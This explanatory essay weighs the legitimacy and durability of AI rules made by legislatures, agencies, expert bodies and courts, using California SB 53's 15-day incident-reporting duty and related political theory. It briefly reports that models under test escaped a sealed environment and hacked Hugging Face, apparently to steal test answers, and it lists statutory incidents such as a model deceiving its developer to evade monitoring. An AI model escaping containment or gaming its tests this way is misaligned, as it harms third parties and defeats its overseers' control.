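# Legitimacy and durability of AI governance rules made by legislatures, agencies, expert bodies and courts

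## Who makes rules for frontier AI, and what legitimacy and durability mean

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very broad data and can do many kinds of work, including long computer tasks with little supervision. Training one takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it, and lawmakers have used computing power to define the category. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws, also defines a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, including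 its affiliates' revenue.

Disputes over rules for these companies are partly about evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma of regulating a technology that changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. The companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge. The harm became less hypothetical in July 2026, when some models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public.

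The other part of the dispute is who should decide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Washington panel in December 2026 where the head of a technology trade group wanted one national standard for all fifty states. A Republican legislator from Utah answered that the states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. A privacy advocate wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. All three thought AI needed more oversight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

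### A small rule to think with

One modest duty keeps these questions concrete: a frontier developer must report a serious safety incident to a public authority within 15 days.

SB 53 contains this duty, in section 22757.13(c) of California's Business and Professions Code. Developers must report to the governor's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident", according to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a developer that monitors its models poorly may report more than 15 days after the incident without missing the deadline. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

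A good deal hangs on the phrase "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or takes them without authority, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The statute reserves this term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
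- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The incident report needs only the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether the developer was using the model internally. It is exempt from California's public records law. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, names only large ones (Counsel Stack, 2026). The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and private citizens cannot sue over a missed report (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

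### The routes by which a rule can arise

The content of this duty does not require a statute. A president could order it, an agency could write it into a regulation, or the developers could promise to follow it. The wording might be identical in each case, but different people would have chosen it and different people could revoke it. The usual position in the United States is as follows.

| Route | Who decides | Who can undo the rule | By what act |
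|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | An elected legislature, normally with the signature of a governor or president | A later legislature; a court; for a state statute, also Congress | Repeal or amendment; a judgment that the statute breaks a constitution; a federal statute that displaces it |
| Executive order | A president or governor | The same official or a successor; the legislature; a court | A new order; a statute; a judgment that the official lacked the power |
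| Agency regulation | Officials of an agency, under a power that a statute gives them | The agency; the legislature; a court | A new rule-making procedure, usually with public comment; a statute; a judgment that the regulation is unlawful |
| Expert standard or code | A committee of specialists, at a standards body or by government appointment | The committee or its parent body; any legislature or agency that gave the standard legal force | Revision or withdrawal; removal of the reference from the law |
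| Court judgment | Judges, in a case that somebody brings | A higher court; the same court in a later case; the legislature, unless the judgment rests on a constitution | Reversal on appeal; overruling; a new statute |
| Company commitment | The company's management | The company's management | A change of company policy |

Real rules often mix these routes. Before SB 53, the major developers were already voluntarily publishing frameworks describing how they handle severe risks. The legislature noted this in its findings and made publication compulsory for large developers. It also drew on expert advice from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which is cited in the findings and set out the "trust but verify" approach that the statute follows. Under the statute, a large developer writes its own framework and faces a penalty for departing from it, but may change the framework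 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

One limit on these routes is that a governor's order cannot amend a statute; only another statute can. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the Hugging Face attack by ordering California agencies to recommend by November 16, among other things, how to widen the set of incidents that developers must report (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He could not widen the set himself because a statute defines it.

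A court can also regulate the same conduct by applying general law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the suit asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties. If the state wins, a judge may set testing rules for one company under a general business law. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

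Companies can make commitments faster than governments can pass laws. In September 2026, the legislators behind the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did so because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They added that a pact would not replace legislation.

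Five legal terms describe how one body can empower, check or outlast another:

- *Delegation* is a legislature's transfer of power to make detailed rules to another body. SB 53 does a little of this: the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule of at least equivalent strictness, and developers may then follow that instead. The Department of Technology, by contrast, may only recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model.
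- *Judicial review* is the power of a court to test a rule against higher-ranking law and to set it aside.
- *Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law in the United States.
- *Entrenchment* is a legal obstacle, such as a supermajority requirement, that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary one.
- A *sunset clause* is a provision that ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

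The main open question about the 15-day duty is whether federal law will preempt it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a different version that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes both versions and notes that she had not released the full text of hers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers an earlier House draft that would have displaced state laws for only three years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, was not reassured by that limit, saying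 that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

### Having the right to rule, and seeming to have it

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Normative legitimacy is a rule-maker's actual right to make binding rules, which only moral argument can establish. Philosophers disagree about what confers this right; candidates include consent, equal votes and good results. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a rule, that its maker had the right to make it. Researchers can measure this belief with surveys or experiments. A usurper may gain perceived legitimacy through propaganda without having any normative legitimacy.

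Writers often use the word "legitimacy" without indicating which meaning they intend. Arnold and Llerena, for instance, write that states will often lack the "political legitimacy" to deal with national security. They may mean that a state legislature has no right to decide such things for the whole country, or that the country would not accept its decisions. An opinion poll would help show whether the country would accept them, but would do very little to settle whether the legislature has the right to make them.

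Both meanings of legitimacy differ from legality. When the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws by executive order, the privacy advocate Alan Butler wrote that the president "does not have the authority" to eliminate them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is a claim about what the law permits. It may well have moral weight too, since most people think officials should stay within their legal powers, but that needs a separate argument. Perceived legitimacy also differs from agreement, because a company can think the 15-day duty is foolish and still accept that California's legislature was entitled to impose it.

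Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, focuses on perceived legitimacy and separates it from performance. His evidence is the history of social media. The platforms gave people cheaper and broader ways to speak, yet still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules of public speech. Some firms responded with written rules and appeals, and Meta set up an oversight board that resembles a court. In Abiri's view, such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot supply the missing authorship by a political community. If he is right, a voluntary promise to report incidents within 15 days has a weaker claim to legitimacy than a statute with the same words, even if every developer keeps the promise.

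Applying Abiri's account to the reporting duty raises the question of whose belief counts. He is mostly concerned with the large public that lives under AI systems' decisions, but the people directly subject to SB 53 are the managers of a few very large companies. They may see the legislature as an intruder while the public sees it as the obvious body to act, or the reverse, so anyone measuring this belief has to state whom they asked.

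Abiri also links legitimacy to durability, writing that voluntary compliance, cooperation and durable policy all depend on recognition and not on performance alone. This is plausible, and many defenders of democratic procedure would like it to be true, but it is an empirical claim. Testing it requires a definition of durability that does not already assume recognition.

### What it is for a rule to last

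Durability is how long a rule stays in force with its main content intact. Whether the rule works is a separate matter. For example, the 15-day duty was in force, unamended, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it did not compel a report of that incident, the best known of the rule's first year. Arnold and Llerena concluded that the duty arguably did not apply, because the incident did not clearly fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception of the developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Each element was open to doubt, especially the higher risk. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state took the same view of the threshold.

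Deciding whether a rule has survived "with its main content intact" takes some judgment. In September 2026 California repealed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law on children's data, but most of its substance seems to have survived. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the replacement as similar but stricter. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving notice, and Butler's group says that many important safety and testing requirements disappeared. Counting repeals alone would treat the two events alike, which is one problem in measuring whether rules survive.

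Mere inertia is harder to detect. A rule may stay on the books because people value and defend it, because nobody has got round to removing it, or because its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. Its age does not distinguish these cases, but it helps to know whether anyone with the power to end the rule has seriously tried, and what happened. By that standard, we can learn rather little from SB 53's eleven months in force. Bills in Congress threaten laws like it, but none had passed by the start of December 2026.

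### How legitimacy and durability come apart

The clearest short examples predate AI. In the winter of 1973–74, during an oil embargo, Congress adopted two energy-saving rules within weeks of each other. One put the country on year-round daylight saving time. The public favoured it at first, and hardly anyone doubted that Congress had the authority to set the nation's clocks. Then children had to go to school in the dark, and Congress restored standard time before the next winter. The other rule was a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Many people in the western states thought the federal government had no right to set speed limits, and enormous numbers of drivers broke this one. Congress relaxed it for some rural roads in 1987, but it lasted until 1995.

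The same legislature made both rules, so its general standing with the public cannot explain the difference. These two anecdotes rule out the simple version in which an accepted rule lasts and a resented one falls, but they do not refute Abiri, because recognition might still make rules last longer on average.

AI law is too young to offer equally clear cases. Colorado's act ended early, but there is no good evidence that people had widely accepted it. SB 53 is closer to a rule that lasts despite resistance. OpenAI opposed it, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its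 AI safety laws*. One opponent's reversal after eight months, following its own accident, is weak evidence about how resented rules fare in general.

Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, had support but never became law. It would have required large developers to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, much as in California. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.

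## Theories of what gives a rule democratic authority

A rule has authority over someone if she has a moral duty to obey it even when she disagrees with it. She may also comply because she fears a fine or thinks the rule is sensible, but those reasons are separate from the duty. Philosophers and political scientists have offered several accounts of where such a duty could come from. Most of these accounts are about whole systems of government, so applying them to a single reporting requirement takes some care.

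The duty to report incidents within 15 days, discussed in the previous section, could come from a legislature, a committee or a judge. California's legislature enacted it in SB 53. A committee of AI safety specialists could also impose it, and it matters whether a legislature gave the committee this power and can take it back (a delegated committee) or the committee rules in its own right (a freestanding one). A judge could order a developer to report incidents within 15 days as a remedy in a suit like California's against OpenAI. The judge would be applying an ordinary statute, which the legislature could still amend.

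### Government by the people and for the people

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, drew two separate grounds for obedience from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. The input argument is that binding decisions should express the preferences of the people they bind, who should then comply because they are governing themselves. The output argument is that people should obey decisions that serve the common interest by solving problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, because solving these problems gives people more control over their common fate.

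Scharpf himself identified a weakness in each argument. "The people" disagree, and a minority has little reason to regard a majority's decision as its own unless the majority gives some weight to the minority's welfare. On the output side, the usual protections against misuse of power (courts, independent agencies, vetoes) also make it harder for governments to act. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, Scharpf (2003) answered that constitutional democracies combine the two, and that success on one side does not fully make up for failure on the other. Elected bodies generally retain control over agencies, since an ordinary statute can reverse an agency's choices or end its independence.

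The legislature has the strongest input legitimacy. The delegated committee and the judge get their democratic authority from statutes, and the freestanding committee has none. It is less clear which maker has the most output legitimacy. The same wording has the same direct benefits whichever of the three adopts it, so they differ only in how well they draft, enforce and revise rules. Specialists might have written a definition of "critical safety incident" that clearly covered the Hugging Face attack. A judge would know one company's conduct in detail but could bind only that company.

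Scharpf also held that a policy needs more justification the more important the interests it overrides. Filing a short report costs a developer little, whereas a ban on training a model could cost it billions. A rule-maker with modest credentials might therefore have enough authority to require the report but far too little to impose the ban.

Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added the criterion of throughput legitimacy, which is how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the governing process is between input and output. She argued that a good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but that a corrupt or biased one discredits even a popular and effective policy. A committee that drafted the reporting duty in private with the developers' staff would fail this criterion even if the draft were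 good.

Critics have questioned whether throughput has any moral foundation of its own. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, largely accept the theoretical criticism and defend the concept as a tool for finding faults and suggesting reforms. They concede that its criteria can conflict. This limited defense seems right, because Schmidt's asymmetry is mostly about perceived legitimacy, or what the public can be brought to believe. A moral argument would still have to show that a biased process cancels a body's right to rule.

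### Equal votes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron put the case for legislatures in terms of what one could say to a citizen on the losing side. The argument of Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case against Judicial Review*, runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree in good faith about what the rule should be, and further argument will not end the disagreement.
2. They need a common rule anyway.
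3. Each of them has a moral claim to count as an equal in making it.
4. Majority voting among representatives, whom voters also choose by majority, honours that claim better than the available alternatives.
5. So the losers have reason to accept the result, even if they still think it wrong.

A citizen who loses may ask why these people got to decide instead of her, and why the ones who agreed with her did not get more weight. A legislature can answer the first question by saying that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members. It can answer the second by saying that majority voting favours no outcome in advance and gives each view as much weight as is compatible with equal weight for the others. A supreme court can say that elected politicians appointed its members, which Waldron considers "staggeringly inadequate" by comparison. He also points out that judges settle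 their own disagreements by majority vote. Judges don't represent anyone, so they can't justify this as legislators can, by saying that they stand in for citizens who are equals.

Waldron had made a similar argument in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Eisgruber's comment on the book, *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002), questioned the fourth step, asking how equal respect leads to majoritarian legislatures. A lottery also treats people equally, and arguably so does a constitution that protects each person from the rest. Waldron's reply assumes a legislature in reasonably good order and requires only reasonable fairness. He allows that if one institution were clearly better at finding out what rights people have, that would count heavily in its favour, but he does not think courts are clearly better.

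He objects to courts overruling legislatures on questions of rights, a dispute that belongs with the rules courts make. The judge in the OpenAI suit would be doing something milder, applying the legislature's own statute on business conduct. But a general statute does not contain the number 15 or a list of reportable incidents. The losing side's question becomes stronger as the judge has to invent more of these details.

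Thomas Christiano also defends equal votes, but he begins with justice. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he holds that a just society advances everyone's interests equally. Its members disagree about what that involves, and each has an interest in having her judgment respected. Society should therefore treat them as equals in a way that all of them can see, which he calls public equality. It does this by giving them an equal say in making law, basic liberal rights and an economic minimum. Democratic law has authority because it realises public equality, and loses that authority where it plainly violates public equality. For example, a statute barring one innocent citizen from voting in a single election would have no authority, however large the majority behind it.

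In the same symposium, C. L. Ten worried that Christiano's view makes democracy a mere means to good results, since it lets some very bad results cancel democratic authority. Christiano replies that something can be valuable in itself but only under certain conditions. Pleasure may be an example, if a sadist's pleasure is worth nothing. On Christiano's view, most unjust laws keep their authority, and only a public denial of equality removes it.

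He does make an exception for persistent minorities, groups that almost never get their way. Frontier developers will always be a tiny minority of voters, so they might claim that exception. Their claim looks weak because their allies win quite often. For example, Utah's version of the reporting duty died in the state senate.

### Why knowing better may not be enough

The argument for epistocracy, or rule by the wise, is that political questions have right answers, some people know these answers better than others, and those people should rule. Many democrats attack the first or second claim. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund is willing to grant both but rejects the third, calling the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He points out that a doctor may operate on us because we have consented, but most people have never consented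 to their government.

Estlund calls his own view epistemic proceduralism. He holds that a justification for power over others must be acceptable to every reasonable (he says "qualified") point of view. No list of wise rulers would pass this test, because reasonable people will dispute who belongs on it and because an educated group may share biases that nobody has yet identified. Letting everyone vote avoids ranking people by their wisdom. A coin toss would avoid this too, so Estlund adds that the procedure must tend to do better than chance. A law made this way binds people even when the procedure gets the answer wrong, much as a jury's verdict binds a jailer who privately doubts it.

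Mulligan objects that the acceptability test also rules out democracy, since no political arrangement is beyond reasonable objection. Estlund can reply that a voter who loses one decision under majority rule may win the next, whereas epistocracy places some people "formally and permanently" under the rule of others, in a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote. They doubt that representative government escapes this charge, even if direct democracy does, because legislators make decisions that their voters cannot. Voters can still remove legislators, which is an important difference from epistocracy, though a smaller one than Estlund's wording suggests. In another paper Estlund wants an answer to epistocracy that is "clearer and more powerful than what we have so far", and *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that his objection does not rule out every form of it.

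A freestanding committee would commit the fallacy if it claimed the right to rule because of its knowledge. A committee that the legislature has given power to can avoid it, because its expertise explains why the legislature chose it, and the developers' duty to obey comes from the legislature.

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy by arguing that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by an incompetent body. If a jury convicted someone without listening to the evidence, for example, nobody should enforce the verdict. He thinks universal suffrage gives many uninformed and irrational voters power over others, so excluding them would be less unjust than letting them vote. The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his reply to Estlund, in which he says that it is a fallacy to think expertise is sufficient for power, but that his argument requires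 only that incompetence disqualify people from it.

One objection is that a group can be more competent than its members, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. Waldron mentions the theorem as a possible defence of voting among judges. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that each person is right with probability *p*, and that they judge independently. If *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows. Five experts who are each right 80 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 94 percent of the time. In a legislature of 101 members who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, that rises to about 98 percent, which is higher than the figure for the experts.

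Brennan can reply that if voters or legislators are right less than half the time, the theorem implies that adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. The theorem's assumption of independence is also doubtful, since legislators vote with their parties and experts read the same papers. Nobody has measured how often any of these groups is right about AI rules. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53, which is some evidence about the legislature's competence, but it is one case, and the legislature had drawn on expert advice.

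### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) starts from the reasons people already have to act, regardless of what anyone commands, rather than from procedures. A developer, for example, has strong reason to warn others when its model has hurt someone. An authority should base its directives on such reasons. If following a directive would help a person act on those reasons better than relying on her own judgment would, the directive binds her, and she should let it replace her own weighing of the case. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

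On this view, a statute may morally bind a careless developer but not a scrupulous one that already reports incidents sooner and more fully than the statute requires. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff uses the term "authority gaps" for laws that a state enforces but that do not morally bind their subjects. He considers whether laws made democratically might leave fewer such gaps.

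The standard objection to Raz's test is that a wise despot would pass it. His defenders can answer that people often have reason to settle matters together, which a despot cannot help them do. The strength of this answer depends on how much weight one gives that reason, so the dispute over equal votes arises again.

*Authority and Expertise* adds that experts' authority can make up for a person's unreliability only if her decision to obey them is not open to much the same failing. An AI developer's unreliability about its own incidents presumably comes less from ignorance than from an interest in keeping quiet. If the developer could choose which experts to obey, the same interest would guide its choice. A committee that others appoint may therefore have authority over developers that a committee they chose themselves would lack.

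### Public reasons, blind trust and the power to object

Jürgen Habermas argues in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that modern societies contain too many worldviews for religion or tradition to justify law, so its justification has to come from discussion. On his account, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion, and a statute is legitimate if citizens could assent to it through a legally organised process of this kind. Scharpf reads such deliberative theories as linking input and output, because the right sort of discussion gives its "fallible results" what Habermas calls "the presumption of being reasonable".

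Actual discussions fall well short of Habermas's ideal. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) reviews the criticisms that an apparent consensus can conceal who was left out and that formal debate favours people who are good at it. A follower of Habermas can treat the ideal as a standard for criticising real debates, and because decisions are considered fallible, the losers may reopen the question. A harder problem, which Trejo Mathys thinks both Habermas and Estlund face, is explaining why a decision should not be left to the best reasoners if its authority depends partly on the quality of the reasoning.

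Cristina Lafont's *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they live under. When they defer blindly to a group whose decisions they can neither check nor influence, they have no assurance that the results match their considered views. Lafont applies this to experts and also to mini-publics, small groups of randomly chosen citizens who study a question and deliberate. The participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, but everyone else must simply obey without having heard those reasons.

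Lafont objects to blind deference. Citizens can trust experts, as they trust engineers about bridges, without deferring blindly if they can demand reasons, challenge the answer and replace the people who gave it. She welcomes mini-publics that inform public debate instead of settling it. By this standard, the AI companies' own experiments achieve little. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude, and Meta piloted citizen assemblies. Cohen and Suzor note that in such exercises the company typically controls the agenda and decides what happens to the recommendations.

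Philip Pettit emphasises the power to object more than agreement. He understands freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that no one else has unchecked power over you. A government dominates its citizens unless they can force it to act on their common interests. Elections help, but a majority may overlook an interest that only a minority sees threatened. People therefore also need ways to contest particular decisions, such as courts and ombudsmen. Cohen and Suzor apply the idea to AI companies and name three conditions: affected people must be able to organise, power must be divided, and information must be available from independent sources.

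Contesting a decision costs money, and in AI the developers have most of it. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge the expense and hope that organised groups can share it. It also helps that a challenger gains a hearing, not a veto. Opponents of SB 53 can return to the legislature every year. But the law exempts incident reports from public records requests and private citizens cannot sue, so someone who suspects a developer of hiding an incident can do very little to contest it.

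### Verdicts on the 15-day duty

The table applies each account to the three makers. "Delegated" describes a committee whose power a legislature can revoke.

| Account | Legislature | Expert body | Court | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Strong | Borrowed if delegated, otherwise none | Borrowed from the statute it applies | Mostly values |
| Output | Good if its definitions catch real incidents | Good if expertise improves the definitions | Good for one company, patchy for the industry | Facts |
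| Throughput | Good after open hearings | Poor if it meets privately with developers | Public reasons, few participants | Facts about the process |
| Equal votes | Strong | Acceptable only if delegated | Acceptable for applying a statute, weak for inventing a code | Values |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Binding if it beats chance | Binding only if delegated | Binding as an application of statute | Both |
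| Competence (Brennan) | Doubtful if members do not understand AI | Strong if members are able and honest | Depends on the evidence the parties bring | Both |
| Service (Raz) | Binds developers that do better by obeying | The same test | The same test | Mostly facts, company by company |
| Public justification | Strong if public debate shaped the rule | Good as an adviser, weak as the final judge | Good if it applies publicly justified law | Both |
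| No blind deference | Good while citizens can follow and influence it | Fails if citizens must simply trust it | Good as a way to reopen debate | Both |
| Power to contest | Good at enactment, weaker afterwards because reports are secret | Poor without an appeal | Good for those able to sue | Mostly facts about access |

Delegation changes the expert column most. A freestanding committee can do well on output, competence and service, and badly on nearly everything else. If the same specialists hold power that a legislature can revoke, most of the objections weaken. For a modest rule like this one, the choice between legislators and experts matters less than whether elected officials can overrule the experts.

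Evidence could settle some of the remaining disagreement. Researchers could take a list of known AI incidents and count how many each maker's definition would have caught. The count would bear on output, on Raz's test and on half of Brennan's case, but it would not settle the disagreement between Waldron and Brennan. Even if both accepted that a committee would catch 90 percent of incidents and a legislature 70 percent, Waldron could still hold that the developers and the public are owed a rule made by people they had an equal part in choosing, and Brennan that they are owed a competent one. A large enough gap might move Waldron, who leaves room for clear superiority, but he does not say how large it must be. Experiments, rather than these verdicts, would have to show whether people in fact accept rules more readily from one maker than another.

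### Whether AI is a special case

Some people think AI changes this discussion because knowledge about it is so unequal. They argue that good rules require knowledge of what the models can do, that a few companies hold most of that knowledge, and that legislators cannot acquire it in time. They conclude that experts, or the companies themselves, should write the rules.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion does not follow. An outside committee lacks the companies' private knowledge too, unless it recruits from them, which brings in their interests. Many of a rule-maker's decisions are also not technical. An engineer can estimate the chance of a deadly accident, but has no special insight into whether SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk should be 50 casualties or 5. Where a legislature lacks knowledge, it can order the companies to share it, as the 15-day duty does, so unequal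 knowledge is a poor reason for it to give up the power to adopt such duties.

The inequality is more awkward for Raz's account. In his easiest cases the authority knows more than the subject, as a doctor knows more than a patient, but AI developers know more than the legislature. The legislature would have no authority over them if knowledge were all that mattered, but an authority can also help people who know what they ought to do and are badly placed to do it. A developer that discloses an accident alone may lose customers to a rival that hides one. If all developers must report accidents, each is less disadvantaged by disclosing, and the legislature can impose that requirement without knowing more than they do about the technology.

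Drug companies and banks have also long known more about their products than their regulators do. AI developers may differ in knowing unusually little about their own products. SB 53, for example, counts a model deceiving its developer as a critical incident, a risk that drugs do not pose. Developers' limited knowledge weakens the case for leaving the rules to them.

The other claim is that AI's risks fall on people who have no vote. A model trained in California can injure people in Ohio or Kenya, and people not yet born. Scharpf described the general problem in 1998 with an example from monetary policy. Germany's central bank could set interest rates that were fully legitimate at home but caused unemployment in France, where no voter had authorised them. Climate policy and nuclear weapons also put people at risk who have no vote, so this problem is not new with AI either, although AI may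 expose a very large number of people.

The input and equality arguments leave a gap concerning people abroad who are affected by a country's rules. Christiano ties the case for democracy to groups whose members have roughly equal stakes in a shared set of institutions. He accepts that Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans should have some say in what happens in the United States, but thinks that for now they should get it through fair negotiation between governments that represent them. A Kenyan member of an international expert committee would not give Kenyans a say unless they had chosen her. A court could hear a foreign victim, but generally only after the harm.

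Outsiders' lack of a vote gives them a stronger objection to a weak reporting rule, or to a federal law that displaces a strong one, than to the reporting duty itself. The duty mainly burdens developers, whose managers and staff can mostly vote in the United States, and it protects outsiders along with everyone else. A Kenyan would likely complain that California requires too little, or that the reports go to a state office that need not tell her government.

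No procedure can consult future people or let them negotiate. Experts or judges may claim to act as their trustees, but future people cannot dismiss a trustee who gets it wrong. An output argument can take their interests into account. It also supports protective rules that are hard to repeal, since today's voters may be tempted to save money in ways that harm their descendants. The equality argument weighs against entrenching rules in this way, because the people of 2060 will have as strong a claim to make their own rules as Californians had in 2025, and entrenchment would limit their ability to do so in order to protect them.

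## Whether people accept rules more readily from some bodies than from others

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler and his team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and about half of them again a year later. The residents said how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and courts. Those who considered the authorities legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of being caught. Residents' opinions of the authorities depended more on whether they felt fairly treated than on whether they got what they wanted.

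The procedural-justice hypothesis, which comes mainly from Tyler's work, is that people are more willing to comply with a decision they dislike if they think the authority reached it fairly. Researchers usually look at three aspects of fairness: voice (a chance to put one's case), consistency (an absence of bias) and dignity (respectful treatment). If the hypothesis holds for AI rules, a legislature that hears everyone out can expect more cooperation from people who opposed a rule.

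A survey like Tyler's compares one set of beliefs with another, so it can't show why people think a procedure is fair. They may think so because they liked the result. To find out, a researcher has to vary the procedure and measure whether acceptance changes. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness and found that only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure. Only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision.

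### Who decided, and who won

Esaiasson and colleagues then ran 28 experiments in Sweden. Most used short invented scenarios. In one, people read that their municipality was considering a ban on religious symbols in schools and said whether they favoured it. They then learned that local citizens, elected politicians or expert administrators had decided for or against the ban. Nine were field experiments in which high school classes received about $290 on average to give to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The researchers randomly assigned how each class would decide.

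Afterwards people rated the fairness of the process and answered the question "How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?", both on seven-point scales. The analysis converts these to scales from 0 to 1 and estimates five effects:

- *a*: the procedure's effect on perceived fairness
- *b*: the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance
- *c*: the effect of getting one's preferred outcome on perceived fairness
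- *d*: the direct effect of that outcome on acceptance
- *e*: any direct effect of the procedure on acceptance

In an experiment with 312 adults, most of them travellers at Gothenburg's central station, getting the preferred outcome increased acceptance of a decision more than holding a referendum did. Participants thought a referendum fairer than a decision by administrators (0.285), and those who thought the process fair were more accepting (0.378). Multiplying these two effects and adding the procedure's direct effect on acceptance (−0.011) gives a total effect of about 0.10. The same calculation for the outcome is 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323, or about 0.40. On the original seven-point scale, a referendum raised acceptance by just over half a point, and getting the preferred outcome raised it by nearly two and a half.

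The table gives these totals for some of the comparisons. An asterisk marks a procedural effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Every outcome effect meets that standard.

| Comparison | People | Effect of the procedure | Effect of the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum instead of expert administrators (religious symbols) | 312 adults | 0.10* | 0.40 |
| Referendum instead of elected politicians (religious symbols) | 299 adults | 0.01 | 0.33 |
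| Referendum instead of elected politicians (ban on begging) | 1,001 adults, national sample | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Class vote instead of representatives (real money) | 240 students | 0.07* | 0.16 |
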